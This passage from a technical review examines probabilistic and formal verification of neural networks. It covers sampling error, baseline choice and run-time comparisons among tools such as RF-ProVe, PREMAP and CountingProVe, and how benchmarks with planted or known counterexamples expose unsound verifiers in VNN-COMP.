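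On the first three tests, coverage is nearly equal because the methods stop soon after they reach the same target, so the meaningful comparison is the number of regions. On Dubins Rejoin, RF-ProVe is better on both coverage and number of regions.

However, the regions are not equivalent. PREMAP returns polytopes, which take more numbers to describe than boxes, although the paper describes all the methods as returning boxes. RF-ProVe's lists are shorter partly because its boxes may overlap and extend slightly past the border of the safe set. For example, covering a safe set shaped like a plus sign takes two boxes if they can overlap and three if they can't.

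### Sampling error in a coverage figure

Each coverage figure in the RF-ProVe comparison is estimated from 10,000 random inputs. If n of these inputs belong to the target set and a share c of those n lies in the listed regions, the standard error of the coverage estimate is √(c(1 − c)/n).

With n = 10,000 sampled inputs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.6 percentage points on either side of an estimate near 90%, and 0.85 points on either side of one near 75%. The margins are wider if the inputs are drawn from the whole input set, because only those in the target set count. If the target set makes up a tenth of the input set, about 1,000 inputs count, and the margins grow to 1.9 and 2.7 points.

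This is accurate enough to separate 78.7% from 90.1% on Dubins Rejoin, but not to establish that RF-ProVe's 90.08% exceeds the 90% target, even as an average of three runs. RF-ProVe stops the first time its estimate reaches the target, so it is more likely to stop on an estimate that is too high than on one that is too low. The reported figures are therefore slightly too high on average. Calculating them from a new sample drawn after the program stops would remove this bias.

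PREMAP2 uses bootstrapping to report the uncertainty in its volume estimates. It resamples its existing inputs with replacement about a thousand times, recalculates the volumes each time, and uses the spread of the results as a confidence interval. With 2,000 samples for each part of the input set, Björklund and colleagues found that most of the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide. They also checked that the original estimates fell inside the intervals at least 90% of the time, but the estimates and intervals come from the same samples, so this doesn't show how often the intervals contain the true volume.

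Sampling error can exceed the gap between a method's bounds. Björklund and colleagues ran a fairness test on a network with three inputs and two hidden neurons, estimating how often the network predicts a high income for men. PREMAP2 split both neurons, which made its description of the network exact, and its lower and upper bounds coincided at 69.5%. PV, which calculates probabilities without sampling, placed the rate between 67.8% and 68.8%. The inputs were not equally likely, so a few samples carried most of the weight, and the effective sample size was only about 7% of the actual size. PREMAP2's figure varied by about 1.5 percentage points between runs.

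## Run times and the choice of baseline

Whether a method seems scalable depends heavily on the baseline its developers choose. CountingProVe took about four hours to estimate the violation rate of one ACAS Xu network. That is faster than an exact counter, which had still not finished after 24 hours, but far slower than random sampling, which gives a more precise estimate in about half a second.

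### Against exact counting

In the counting paper, Marzari and colleagues compared CountingProVe with an exact counter that calls a decision verifier on every box. The verifier was BaB, a branch-and-bound method from the library NeuralVerification.jl. Both counters ran on a desktop with an Intel i7-9700K processor and an Nvidia RTX 2070 Super graphics card.

| Networks | Inputs | Exact counter | CountingProVe |
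|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 196–234 min | 34–45 min |
| Random | 5 | Stopped after 24 h | 121–124 min |
| Random | 10 | Stopped after 24 h | 300 min |
| ACAS Xu, property 2 | 5 | Stopped after 24 h | 213–251 min |

On the two-input networks, CountingProVe was about five times faster. On ACAS Xu it was at least six times faster on average, but the exact factor is unknown because not all runs finished.

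The two counters also used different verifiers. CountingProVe used ProVe, which checks many boxes at once on the graphics card, for its small exact counts. The choice of verifier explains little of CountingProVe's speed, because on one five-input network it took 150 minutes with ProVe and 185 minutes with BaB. By the time it calls the verifier, the remaining box is so small that any verifier finishes quickly.

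An exact counter also has to deal with large boxes, so a better verifier can help it much more. A later exact counter by Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, which uses tighter bounds and a graphics card, took 4.5 to 12.5 hours on networks 4_3, 4_9 and 5_8, compared with about four hours on each for CountingProVe. The experiments were separate, so the comparison is rough, but CountingProVe is only about one to three times as fast as this baseline. The exact counter also returns the exact rate, while CountingProVe's intervals for the three networks were 2.3 to 2.7 percentage points wide.

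A sound approximate method is an even harder baseline to beat. After one minute, PV's bounds for the same three networks were 1.55 to 1.65 points apart. That gap was narrower than CountingProVe's after four hours, and PV's bounds hold with certainty. Boetius and colleagues deliberately ran PV on less powerful hardware than the earlier experiments used, so faster hardware does not explain the difference.

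CountingProVe's run time depends largely on its settings. It makes 350 repetitions with at least 45 cuts each on every ACAS Xu network, so the times vary little between networks. On the two-input network Model_2_56, the standard settings took 34 minutes, while the five repetitions that produced the 65-point interval took 32 seconds. Marzari and colleagues note that they had not optimised the program and that the repetitions could run in parallel. Running them in parallel would shorten the run time considerably but would not narrow the interval.

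### Against a decision verifier

In the counting paper, α,β-CROWN decided property 2 in 8 to 85 seconds per network.

Marzari and colleagues point out that these runs do not count the violating points, and that a second call to the verifier may return the same counterexample. On network 2_7, they contrast this single counterexample with CountingProVe's lower bound of 2.35%, which they convert to at least 23,547 violating points.

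A proof that a network is safe, however, also shows that it has zero violations. α,β-CROWN proved network 3_3 safe in 74 seconds, while CountingProVe ran for 245 minutes on the same network without ruling out violations. It therefore makes sense to run a decision verifier before a counter, since the verifier's answer may make the counter unnecessary.

### Against random sampling

The simplest way to estimate a violation rate is the Monte Carlo method, which draws random inputs, runs the network on each and counts the violations. The counting paper did not include it as a baseline. In the enumeration paper, Marzari and colleagues used a million random inputs per network as a reference for ε-ProVe. This took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds on a computer with an Apple M2 chip, for both ACAS Xu and the navigation networks with 22 inputs.

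The precision of such an estimate is easy to calculate. If the violation rate is v and the sample has n inputs, the 99% interval extends on either side of the estimate by about

2.58 × √(v(1 − v)/n).

For ACAS Xu network 2_1, v is 0.75% and n is a million, which gives a margin of error of 0.022 percentage points and an interval from about 0.73% to 0.77%. CountingProVe's interval for the same network, also at a stated confidence of 99%, runs from 0.45% to 5.01%. It is 4.56 points wide, about a hundred times as wide as the sampling interval.

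| Method | Result for network 2_1, property 2 | Time | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counter with BaB | None | Stopped after 24 h | i7-9700K, RTX 2070 Super |
| CountingProVe | Violation rate of 0.45–5.01% | 246 min | i7-9700K, RTX 2070 Super |
| ε-ProVe | 2,462 boxes, 97.47% of the input set | 26.9 s | Apple M2 |
| One million random inputs | Violation rate of 0.73–0.77% | 0.6 s | Apple M2 |

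CountingProVe took about 25,000 times as long as sampling. The computers differ, but not by anything close to that factor.

CountingProVe's theorem gives its interval a probabilistic guarantee, and sampling has theorems that do the same. The formula above uses a normal approximation, which is very good when the sample contains 7,500 violations. Hoeffding's inequality needs no approximation, holds for any violation rate, and gives a margin of 0.16 points for a million inputs. By the same inequality, about 5,100 random inputs are enough for an interval as narrow as CountingProVe's on network 2_1.

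CountingProVe draws more samples than this before it finishes its first cut. Its ACAS Xu settings require 3 million violations at each cut, and finding that many in the whole input set takes at least 3 million draws. Those draws would already be enough to estimate the violation rate of network 2_1 to within 0.013 percentage points.

#### Sampling does not locate regions

Marzari and colleagues reply that Monte Carlo sampling estimates the safe rate but does not show where the safe regions are. This is a good defence of ε-ProVe, which took 45 times as long as sampling on network 2_1 but returned a list of boxes. Much of the extra time probably went into further sampling. A program that repeatedly cuts boxes in two and ends up with 2,462 safe ones must test at least 4,923 boxes, which requires about 17 million inputs at 3,500 per box.

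The argument does not help CountingProVe, which returns two percentages and no regions.

How useful the locations are depends on the application. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists retraining, shielding and estimating the size of the unsafe regions among the applications of preimages. Random sampling alone can estimate the size. It also helps with retraining, because the million inputs sampled for network 2_1 include about 7,500 violations that a developer can add to the training data.

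Regions can still be better for training than scattered points, as they were in the robot-arm experiment in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*. Isolated points, however many there are, also can't establish a rule that covers every input in a region.

#### Rare violations

A second reply is that sampling becomes less useful as violations become rarer. The margin of error shrinks in absolute terms but grows relative to the rate being estimated. The table shows this relative margin for a million draws, and the number of draws needed to reduce the 99% margin to a tenth of the rate. The times assume half a second per million draws.

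| Violation rate | Violations expected in a million draws | Margin relative to the rate | Draws for a 10% margin | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75% (ACAS Xu 2_1) | 7,500 | 3% | 88,000 | 0.04 s |
| 0.15% (ACAS Xu 4_9) | 1,500 | 6.6% | 440,000 | 0.2 s |
| 0.00012% (three-input network) | 1.2 | Too few to estimate | 550 million | 4.6 min |
| One in a billion | 0.001 | Too few to estimate | 660 billion | 3.8 days |

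The objection is correct but matters little on ACAS Xu, where even the lowest violation rate in the enumeration paper takes a fraction of a second to estimate well. It would matter for a controller that must fail less than once in a billion cases.

CountingProVe does not solve the problem either, because its interval has a minimum width however small the rate is. Sound methods can in principle settle such cases, but they also have trouble with them in practice. PV's bounds for network 4_9 are certain to contain the true rate, but they were still 0.21 points apart after an hour, while a million random inputs give a 99% interval about 0.02 points wide.

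### Four enumeration methods side by side

Random sampling cannot replace a list of regions, so an enumeration method needs other enumeration methods as its baselines. In their paper on RF-ProVe, Marzari and colleagues compared it with PREMAP, ε-ProVe and the exact method of Matoba and Fleuret. They did all the runs on a computer with an i7-9700K processor and an RTX 2070 graphics card.

The coverage target was 90% for VCAS and Dubins Rejoin and 75% for Cartpole and Lunar Lander. RF-ProVe ran with its usual limit of 0.5% impurity, and its results are averages over three random starts.

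| Task and target | Exact | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS, 90% | 6,352 s | 12.8 s | 0.65 s | 0.3 s |
| Cartpole, 75% | Not run | 32.4 s | 2 s | 4.5 s |
| Lunar Lander, 75% | Not run | 85.4 s | 12.2 s | 59 s |
| Dubins Rejoin, 90% | Not run | 656 s, reached 78.7% | 260 s, reached 85.0% | 66 s, reached 90.1% |

Marzari and colleagues left the exact method out of the last three tasks because it cannot handle networks of that size. On VCAS, the exact method was so slow that every approximate method looks fast in comparison.

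Which of the two sampling methods is faster depends on the task. ε-ProVe was more than twice as fast as RF-ProVe on Cartpole and almost five times as fast on Lunar Lander. RF-ProVe was faster on VCAS and much faster on Dubins Rejoin, where it was the only method to reach the target. Marzari and colleagues write that RF-ProVe needs less computation time across all the tasks, but their figures for Cartpole and Lunar Lander contradict this. RF-ProVe's consistent advantage over ε-ProVe is its shorter lists. On Lunar Lander, it took 47 seconds longer but produced a list about a tenth as long, which may well justify the extra time.

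On Dubins Rejoin, ε-ProVe and PREMAP did not reach 90% coverage, so their times are at best lower bounds on how long they need to reach it. ε-ProVe ran into memory problems, and PREMAP may have stopped at an iteration limit. RF-ProVe still has a clear lead, because it covered more of the preimage in a quarter of ε-ProVe's time and a tenth of PREMAP's.

There is good evidence that the PREMAP baseline ran properly. Its times on VCAS, Cartpole and Lunar Lander are only 6% to 19% longer than those Zhang and colleagues published, with the same numbers of polytopes. Marzari and colleagues describe RF-ProVe as 20 times faster than PREMAP on VCAS, but the times, 12.8 seconds for PREMAP and 0.3 seconds for RF-ProVe, differ by a factor of 43. A factor of 20 fits ε-ProVe's time instead.

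A newer baseline would have made the gap smaller. Björklund and colleagues report that PREMAP2 covered 96.4% of the VCAS preimages in 0.8 seconds on average, using four processor cores and no graphics card. RF-ProVe covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds. On Cartpole, PREMAP2 took 20.6 seconds for 77.6% coverage, compared with RF-ProVe's 4.5 seconds for 76.8%. RF-ProVe is still three to five times as fast on these tasks, instead of seven to 43 times. PREMAP2's regions should also contain no wrong inputs.

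### Fixing the terms of a comparison

A fair comparison has to use the same hardware for every method, or at least report the hardware for each. In the enumeration paper, the table lists 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for ε-ProVe on the random two-input networks and 196 to 234 minutes for the exact counts. ε-ProVe ran on the Apple M2, but the exact times match those in the counting paper to the minute, so they almost certainly come from the older desktop computer. A difference of more than 30,000 times is too large for the change of computer to explain, but a difference of two or three times might not be. More powerful hardware does not always help. Björklund and colleagues ran the control tasks without a graphics card because the networks are so small that using one would have slowed the programs down.

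A baseline's settings can affect its results more than the computer it runs on. Björklund and colleagues ran both versions of PREMAP with neuron splits because their paper is about networks with many inputs. They acknowledge that splitting on inputs might suit some of the control tasks better. With neuron splits and a ten-minute limit, PREMAP covered 26.6% of the preimage on Cartpole, 48.8% on Lunar Lander and none of it on Dubins Rejoin. With input splits, Zhang and colleagues had reached 75% coverage in 31 seconds on the same Cartpole box and in 76 seconds on a wider Lunar Lander box.

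On the same Dubins Rejoin box, PREMAP with input splits reached 75.1% in about three minutes, while PREMAP2 with neuron splits had reached 46.5% when its ten-minute limit expired. Someone who read only the later experiment would conclude that PREMAP cannot handle these tasks at all.

A fair comparison of run times also requires equally accurate results, which for enumeration means equal coverage. In Björklund and colleagues' test with a patch of bright light on a stop sign, PREMAP2 certified nothing at first because its bounds were too loose, then improved quickly, then slowed down as the remaining pieces became small. When two methods progress differently, the one that is faster to a low coverage target can be slower to a higher one, so times at several coverage levels are more informative than a time at one.

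For counting, the equivalent is the width of the interval. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes a method that divides the inputs with regression trees, uses CROWN to check which parts are safe or unsafe, and stops when the undecided probability falls below a tolerance set by the user. Each run time therefore corresponds to a known width. CountingProVe's users instead choose the number of repetitions and learn the width after the run.

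Permitted error also affects speed. Without its resampling step, RF-ProVe took 20 seconds instead of 59 on Lunar Lander and 39 instead of 66 on Dubins Rejoin, but its boxes were much less pure on both tasks. A user who needs the regions only as a source of training examples might prefer the faster version. The scaling experiment with up to 30 synthetic inputs allowed an error of 5%, ten times the limit in the four-way comparison, so its run times do not show how RF-ProVe would scale under the stricter limit.

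The comparison should also account for sampling error. In a second fairness test, on a network with five inputs, PREMAP2 took about 36 seconds to bound the rate of high-income predictions for women between 51.1% and 53.2%. PV used its full ten minutes and only bounded the rate between 46.4% and 55.4%. But PREMAP2's lower and upper bounds varied by about 1.5 and 2.9 points between runs, so its answer is less certain than the narrow range suggests.

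The methods should also return the same kind of output, or the comparison should account for the difference. A method that returns only a count should have to beat random sampling. For a method that lists regions, sampling is a useful check on their total size, but the method should have to beat the run time of the fastest alternative whose list would serve the same purpose.

A time limit lowers any average run time that includes unfinished runs. Björklund and colleagues compared PREMAP and PREMAP2 on patches on traffic signs, using a convolutional network and a ten-minute limit. In the cases that needed splitting, PREMAP reached the coverage target for 30% of the under-approximations and PREMAP2 for 68%. Their average times were 425 and 221 seconds, a ratio of less than two, because each unfinished run counts as only about 600 seconds however long it would have taken.

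Leaving out the unfinished runs would be worse. It would make PREMAP look twice as fast as PREMAP2, even though PREMAP solved fewer than half as many problems. Judging from the published averages, successful runs took about 20 seconds each with PREMAP and about 40 with PREMAP2, because PREMAP finished only the easier cases.

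## Tests with known answers

In VNN-COMP, a verifier that wrongly reports "safe" loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. If no other tool can solve the instance, the verifier gets the same 10 points as it would for a proof.

In 2026, no tool found a violation on any of the 200 instances of ViT, the vision-transformer benchmark, so a program that always printed "safe" would have received full marks. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case from 2023, when the verifier Marabou reported the whole ViT benchmark as safe. Those answers turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

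ACT, which answered "safe" on all 200 instances in 2026, checks its calculated bounds against sampled runs of the network, according to its developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues. A sampled value outside the bounds reveals a bug. But on the distribution-shift benchmark, where eight of the 72 instances have known violations, ACT received credit for one of the eight and penalties on seven instances. The published totals don't separate false "safe" answers from invalid counterexamples, so the cause of the penalties is unclear.

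### Planted counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark, also called SoundnessBench, by training networks to fail at inputs chosen in advance. Each example in this artificial task consists of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers between −1 and 1, with a random label from two classes. In each instance, the verifier must determine whether the network keeps the right label when every number may change by up to 0.2 or 0.5. For each of 26 networks, they made 20 instances and planted a counterexample in ten of them. They included the other ten so that developers cannot assume every instance has one.

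A planted counterexample changes every input by 98% to 100% of the permitted amount, which puts it close to a corner of the input box. The network had to misclassify this point but withstand attacks everywhere else in the box, and these two goals conflict. Zhou and colleagues made the training work in two ways:

- The training stopped rewarding the misclassification once the wrong class led by 0.01, because a larger lead made the point easier for attacks to find.
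- The network trained on attacks from the latest 300 rounds, since correcting for only the newest attack often undid earlier corrections.

After 5,000 rounds, the networks misclassified all 260 planted points. Zhou and colleagues then ran two further tests: projected gradient descent from 1,000 starting points, with 5,000 steps each, and AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. They kept the 206 instances on which every attack failed.

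Four verifiers each had 100 seconds per instance. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT were run once with neuron splits and once with input splits. Three of the four verifiers wrongly reported unsafe instances as safe. Where the two kinds of split gave different results, the table lists the figure for neuron splits first.

| Network | Hidden violations | False "safe": α,β-CROWN | False "safe": NeuralSAT | False "safe": Marabou 2023 |
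|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, change of 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs, change of 0.5 | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both calculate bounds with the library auto_LiRPA. The library assumed that an average-pooling window always moves by its own width, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when a network broke this assumption. Its developers fixed the error with the help of the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in its interaction with the optimiser Gurobi, but nobody has found the exact cause.

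Checking tools against each other can miss a bug in the shared library, because two tools with the same bug will agree. SuperSimple, the baseline in the 2026 competition, also uses auto_LiRPA.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, but neither could process the vision transformers. A tool also passes the test if it runs out of time, because it then makes no claim. On the ordinary instances of the simplest convolutional networks, PyRAT proved 25% safe, while α,β-CROWN with neuron splits proved 45%, so PyRAT had fewer chances to make a false claim.

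### Logical formulas with known answers

SAT ReLU, a benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, builds neural networks from 3-SAT formulas, without training or attacks. Manino generated 100 random formulas, half of them satisfiable, with 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable. Each formula becomes a network with one input per variable, and each input can take any value from 0 to 1. The single hidden layer has one neuron per clause and two per variable.

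The network's first output reaches 1 when the input satisfies the formula. The second is positive unless every input variable is exactly 0 or 1. A violation requires the first output to be at least 1 and the second to be at most 0, so the violations are precisely the satisfying assignments.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and the University of Kent's verifier Bright each solved all 100 instances. SuperSimple solved 65 but received 14 penalties, which left it with −1,450 points. Its attack may have returned inputs close to 0 or 1 but not exactly equal to them.

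The satisfying assignments are isolated points with no volume, as in the four-variable formula used earlier to explain NP-completeness, so the violation rate on a continuous input set is zero even though the property fails. On a grid, the rate depends on the resolution. For the four-variable formula, it is 62.5% if each input can only be 0 or 1, but almost zero with a step of 0.01.

### What sampling can miss

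ε-ProVe's 3,500 samples per box almost never miss a violating share of 0.5%, but the chance of a miss rises quickly for smaller shares.

| Violating share | Chance that 3,500 samples miss it | Samples needed to find it with 99.9% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 in 40 million | 1,400 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 6,900 |
| 0.01% | 70% | 69,000 |
| 0.001% | 97% | 690,000 |
| Zero volume (SAT ReLU) | 100% | No number is enough |

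The planted violations in SoundnessBench probably occupy a very small but nonzero volume. On one network with 25 inputs and a permitted change of 0.5, Zhou and colleagues found that changing each input of a planted point by 0.00026 was enough, on average, to reach the nearest correctly classified point. If a violating region extended that far in every direction, it would fill (0.00026/0.5)²⁵, or about 10⁻⁸², of the input set. The real regions may be longer in some directions, but a random sample would almost certainly still miss them.

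On a satisfiable SAT ReLU instance, ε-ProVe would therefore list the entire input set as safe after its first 3,500 samples. It would very likely do the same on SoundnessBench, unless the box also contained larger violating regions that the attacks had missed. Both lists would satisfy its guarantee, which allows up to 0.5% of a box to violate the property. Neither benchmark can refute such a guarantee, but they show that it cannot replace an answer to the decision problem of whether any input violates the property.

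A violating region that makes up a millionth of the input set fills about a quarter of its box after 18 halvings, so a few samples there would find it. But ε-ProVe cuts a box only after finding both safe and unsafe samples in it. It can therefore find a tiny violating region next to a large one, but will probably miss the same region if it is surrounded by safe inputs.

Testing the guarantee requires boxes whose violation rate is known and close to the limit. If exactly 0.5% of a box violates the property, a run of 1,379 samples should miss every violation about once in 1,000 runs. Ten thousand runs should produce about ten false passes, and many more would reveal an error in the program or its random number generator. Researchers could take such boxes from the two-input random networks, which are small enough for exact counting.

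### When a counterexample is valid

Rounding can make it unclear whether an input violates a property. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the format has too few digits to store the exact sum. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Different hardware and software add up a neuron's inputs in different orders. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

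The organisers therefore published two sets of results. In the official set, a counterexample had to violate the property with no tolerance when they reran it. In the other, it could miss by up to one millionth, which changed some results completely.

On the competition's version of SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN received credit for violations on all 50 instances in both sets of results. Under the exact rule, CORA received credit for 18 "safe" answers and NeuralSAT for 12, although α,β-CROWN found violations on the same instances. With the tolerance, all 30 became penalties. On CIFAR-100, NNV came first under the exact rule with 190 "safe" answers out of 200. With the tolerance, 19 of these became penalties and NNV came last. NNV has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which might explain those answers.

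A tolerance can also make a safe instance count as violated. Suppose an output must be at least 0 and its lowest value on the input set is 0.00005. The property holds, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 the organisers would accept the input that produces this value as a counterexample.

Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must meet the precondition exactly, and the organisers calculate its output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points and can refute another tool's "safe" answer. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but cannot refute a "safe" answer, so two contradictory answers can each earn 10 points.

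Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed program also rounds its results, whereas many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers. A proof that assumes exact numbers may therefore not hold for the network in use. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding on ordinary processors.

Known answers help scoring only if the organisers use them. In 2026, they still penalised a false "safe" on SoundnessBench only if a tool found a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found violations in 45 of the 60 instances, so most of the planted counterexamples are no longer hidden from the best tools. A tool that finds the counterexample first never reaches the proof stage, where a bug in its bounds would show. Vibecheck came first with 53 solved instances, ahead of α,β-CROWN, which solved 59 but received one penalty.

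### SobolBox across benchmarks

SobolBox is one of the few tools that infer safety from sampled outputs and also compete against verifiers. It samples from a Sobol sequence, which spreads the samples evenly over the input set. The table shows its credited "safe" answers, credited violations and penalties, in that order. The 2025 figures come from the official results.

| Benchmark | Instances | Listed inputs | 2025 | 2026 |
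|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL | 32 | 2 | 15 / 17 / 0 | 20 / 12 / 0 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 4 | 59 / 1 / 0 | 59 / 1 / 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 5 | 118 / 43 / 1 | 115 / 42 / 0 |
| cGAN | 21 | 5 | 9 / 10 / 0 | 9 / 10 / 2 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 30 | 795 / 215 / 21 | 0 / 203 / 0 |
| SAT ReLU | 100 | 2–100 | 0 / 10 / 33 | 0 / 49 / 0 |
| Collins RUL | 62 | 400–800 | 19 / 15 / 0 | 1 / 17 / 0 |
| Dist Shift | 72 | 792 | Not entered | 0 / 8 / 0 |

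Sampling worked well on networks with two to five inputs. SobolBox solved every TLL and LinearizeNN instance in both years, and 86.6% of ACAS Xu in 2025 with one penalty. The penalty was on an instance whose violation is evidently hard to find, since NeuralSAT took 96 seconds to find it in 2025 and SuperSimple's attack missed it in 2026.

On safeNLP, however, most of the credit in 2025 is doubtful. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances and found only 433 safe, so at least 362 of SobolBox's 795 "safe" answers contradict its results. Four other tools also reported violations on 636 to 647 instances, so a mistake by α,β-CROWN is unlikely. Under the exact rule, SobolBox still scored 64.4 on this benchmark. With the tolerance of one millionth, its penalties rose from 21 to 403 and its total fell from 6,950 points to −54,170.

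The 2026 version searches more thoroughly. A typical "safe" answer on ACAS Xu took about three seconds in 2025 and more than a minute in 2026. On safeNLP, which has a 20-second limit, the 2026 version gave no "safe" answers and received no penalties, but scored only 18.8. The earlier version, which gave hundreds of apparently false answers, had scored more than three times as much.

The accuracy of "safe" answers based on sampling also depends on how many instances have violations. In 2025, SobolBox received credit for 107 "safe" answers on NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks for databases and video streaming. None of those answers could have been wrong, because α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances safe. On safeNLP, about 60% of the instances had violations, so a "safe" answer could be wrong.

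The 33 penalties on SAT ReLU probably have a different cause, and invalid counterexamples are a more likely explanation than wrong "safe" answers. If SobolBox had answered "safe" whenever its samples missed the isolated violations, it should also have done so on the 50 unsatisfiable formulas and received credit, but it received none. The two output ranges, considered separately, never rule out a violation, because setting every input to ½ satisfies every clause in the usual ReLU encoding and setting each input to 0 or 1 meets the condition on the second output. In 2026, SobolBox had a separate search mode for binary problems, which never answers "safe", and it found 49 of the 50 violations.

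The table cannot show exactly how performance declines with the number of inputs. On Dist Shift, apparently only eight of the 792 listed inputs can vary. Even so, SobolBox gave no "safe" answers there, though it found all eight violations.

### Sampling inside a verifier

In their 2025 paper on probabilistically tightened bounds, Marzari and colleagues instead use random inputs to estimate the range of each neuron. Their method, PT-LiRPA, still encloses the network between linear functions, as CROWN does. Sound ranges can be very loose. In the paper's two-input example, interval arithmetic gives an output range of −56 to 32, while the true range is −33 to 18.9.

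Suppose sound bounds place a neuron's weighted sum between −1 and 3, while sampling gives an estimate of 0.2 to 2.6. CROWN has to approximate this ReLU, but PT-LiRPA can treat it as always active, which tightens the final bounds. If the sum is negative in some tiny part of the input set, the resulting bound may be wrong there, though the paper's bounds from extreme value theory limit the likely size of the error.

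Tests of PT-LiRPA on MNIST and CIFAR classifiers measured the largest change per pixel for which it could certify that the classifier's answer stays the same. At a confidence of at least 99%, the certified change was up to 3.31 times as large as with PROVEN and up to 2.26 times as large as with randomised smoothing, which infers robustness from a classifier's answers to noisy copies of an image. It was up to 3.62 times as large as with CROWN and three of its sound successors.

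Marzari and colleagues describe the sound verifiers as the ground truth, but these tools can confirm PT-LiRPA's answer only up to the change they can certify themselves. If CROWN certifies a change of 0.01 and PT-LiRPA one of 0.03, CROWN's result doesn't show whether the network is robust to changes between those sizes. The same problem affects their second set of experiments, on competition instances that leading formal tools could not settle. An attack could refute a "safe" answer there, but a failed attack would not confirm it.

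SoundnessBench would be a better test for PT-LiRPA than for ε-ProVe. PT-LiRPA's guarantee covers every input in the set, so missing a violation is an error no matter how small the violating region is. If each answer has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number of false "safe" answers on the 206 planted instances is at most about two. Seven or more would be strong evidence against the stated confidence, because that many would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.
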